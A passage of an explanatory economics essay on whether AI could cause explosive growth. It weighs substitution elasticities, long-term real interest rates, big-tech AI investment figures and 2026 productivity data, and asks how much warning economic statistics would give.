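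Nordhaus illustrates the same problem with aircraft crews. Reducing a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot removes the need for pilots. Data on the first change are of little use in predicting when the second will be possible. Low estimates of σ are thus strong evidence that capital accumulation alone will not cause explosive growth with today's technology, but much weaker evidence about growth with future technology.

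### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have reason to think about future technology, so their behaviour could signal a transition earlier than production data. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, and if everyone saves less, borrowers must offer a higher return.

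In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = δ + ηg + m

Here δ is again the discount rate, η is how quickly extra consumption loses value, g is the expected growth of consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If investors were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. In the next table, investors think growth might rise from 2% to 30% after ten years and stay there for the following 20 years. The other values are the same as before.

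| Probability investors give to explosive growth | Yearly real return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The return barely rises at first because a safe bond is most valuable if explosive growth does not happen. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would have nearly the same effect as a 10% chance of explosive growth. A ten-year bond, the kind the Stanford tracker uses, would pay 3% in every row because it would be repaid before growth changed.

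Wachter and Wachter use 2.7% as the real return on 30-year US government bonds in 2026. That return is hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of explosive growth within a few decades, but they could still give it a one-in-ten chance.

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds, and found a similar relationship in 89 countries using professional forecasts of inflation. However, 30 years of data contain only three separate ten-year periods, and growth in these countries never came close to 30%. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size at such high growth rates.

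Interest rates might also rise less than the formula implies. If workers expected automation to reduce their wages, they might save more to own some of the capital, and people who expected valuable new products would have another reason to save. In Wachter and Wachter's model, uncertainty about AI raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors require on shares rises by about three points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the return on government bonds by a further 0.2 to 0.4 points.

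Nordhaus's 2017 revision suggests that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This conflicts with his equations for the accelerating case, in which output is proportional to AK. Since A keeps rising, each new unit of capital produces more than the one before, so the return on capital should rise.

Interest rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing, so economists would need other evidence before attributing a large rise in long-term real rates to AI. Today's moderate rates are compatible with a wide range of beliefs about AI. Chow and colleagues point out that share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

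### What AI investment implies

Companies' spending is another sign of what they expect. The combined capital investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. The comparison with GDP is approximate because some of the spending takes place abroad.

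Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for this investment to break even. They treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as the amount needed to replace equipment that wears out at 25% a year, which implies an initial capital stock of $620 billion. They then add up investment from 2024 to 2027, using their own estimate of $1,090 billion for the last year, and get $2,452 billion. If companies expand their capital in proportion to productivity and then maintain it for three years, productivity must rise by a factor of

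(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 2027 estimate is uncertain because none of the companies has published a forecast for that year. If investment stayed at its 2026 level, the factor would still be about 2.4.

The AI sector produced about 3% of GDP before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. To allow for further advances, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

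| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. The probabilities in the other two rows express maximum uncertainty, not the estimated likelihood of further booms. Wachter and Wachter call the last case "singularity", but 58% over seven years is about 6.8% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, that is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% and far below explosive growth.

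The lower figure depends on companies being right about their future profits. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk to that of the late 1990s, when companies built fibre-optic networks for demand that did not arrive. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately. The required productivity gain ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so competition alone does not explain the spending.

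Their estimate of 5% is still far above Acemoglu's forecast of at most 1% over ten years, which he based on the tasks AI could do in 2024. The companies know more about their own products than outside economists do, but they have been collectively wrong before. Investment is good evidence that well-informed people expect AI to be economically important, but it is weak evidence for either the 58% scenario or a true singularity.

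### Growth and automation in 2026

Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% rise in American real GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and that companies' spending on equipment would have fallen without it. This contribution came from building data centres, not from using them.

Any gains from using AI should appear in productivity. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale without reducing output, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. But in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 readings, growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity was in line with recent levels.

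AI's abilities have changed much faster than these statistics. The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, according to the METR data that Tadepalli used.

Weak links can explain much of the contrast. Suppose AI could do 40% of all cognitive work for free, and that cognitive work earns a third of national income. AI would then do tasks that earn about 13% of income. With the other tasks held fixed, output would rise by 6% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, and by 15% if it were 0.5. Spread over ten years, that is 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be easy to see in the statistics but far from explosive.

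Companies would also need time to achieve these gains, because they must find uses for AI, check its work and reorganise jobs around it. Tests of AI's abilities are therefore better evidence of what companies could soon automate than of what they have automated.

### How much warning the data would give

Nordhaus expected the replacement of labour to "flash warning signals" long before it was complete. According to the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), which reproduces the opening of the 2021 version, he still thought his tests could give early warning. Some critics reply that an acceleration driven by AI research would not show up in economic data until it was well under way, because nothing unusual would happen until AI could improve itself.

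The critics are probably right about the research itself. National accounts generally record a company's own research at cost, so if AI made a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive on the same budget, measured investment would not change. GDP would rise only when the company sold better products or other firms used them.

Explosive growth in the whole economy would be harder to miss, but it could come with little warning. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Overall growth would be an unremarkable 3.0% in the first year, then reach 5.7% in the third, 15% in the fifth and 38% in the seventh. Economists would have about four years between the first clearly unusual figure and explosive growth. If the sector doubled every six months, overall growth would rise from 5% to 42% within two years.

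Investment and electricity generation should rise earlier than GDP, because a sector that doubles every year needs factories, chips and power stations, which companies have to order and build before they can use them. Both are already increasing. But they would also rise if companies were building too many data centres, so these early indicators are less reliable than later ones such as GDP.

Parts of the research-led account can be tested. If AI did most of the work at leading laboratories and AI software efficiency still improved no faster than before, the returns to research would probably be too low for the feedback to sustain itself. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also explain this result, but it too would count against a rapid acceleration.

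The link from research to the economy can also be tested. If AI could do nearly all the work of programmers and designers, but productivity in their industries still had not risen several years later, weak links or slow adoption would be limiting AI's economic effect more than the models with faster growth assume. If robots became common in electronics factories but labour's share of costs along the supply chain stayed the same, self-replicating production would look distant.

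Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario, which can be checked soonest, requires AI to add about 0.8 percentage points a year to American growth between 2024 and 2030. If productivity growth is still close to its long-run average at the end of the decade, the companies will have overestimated what their investment would achieve by then.
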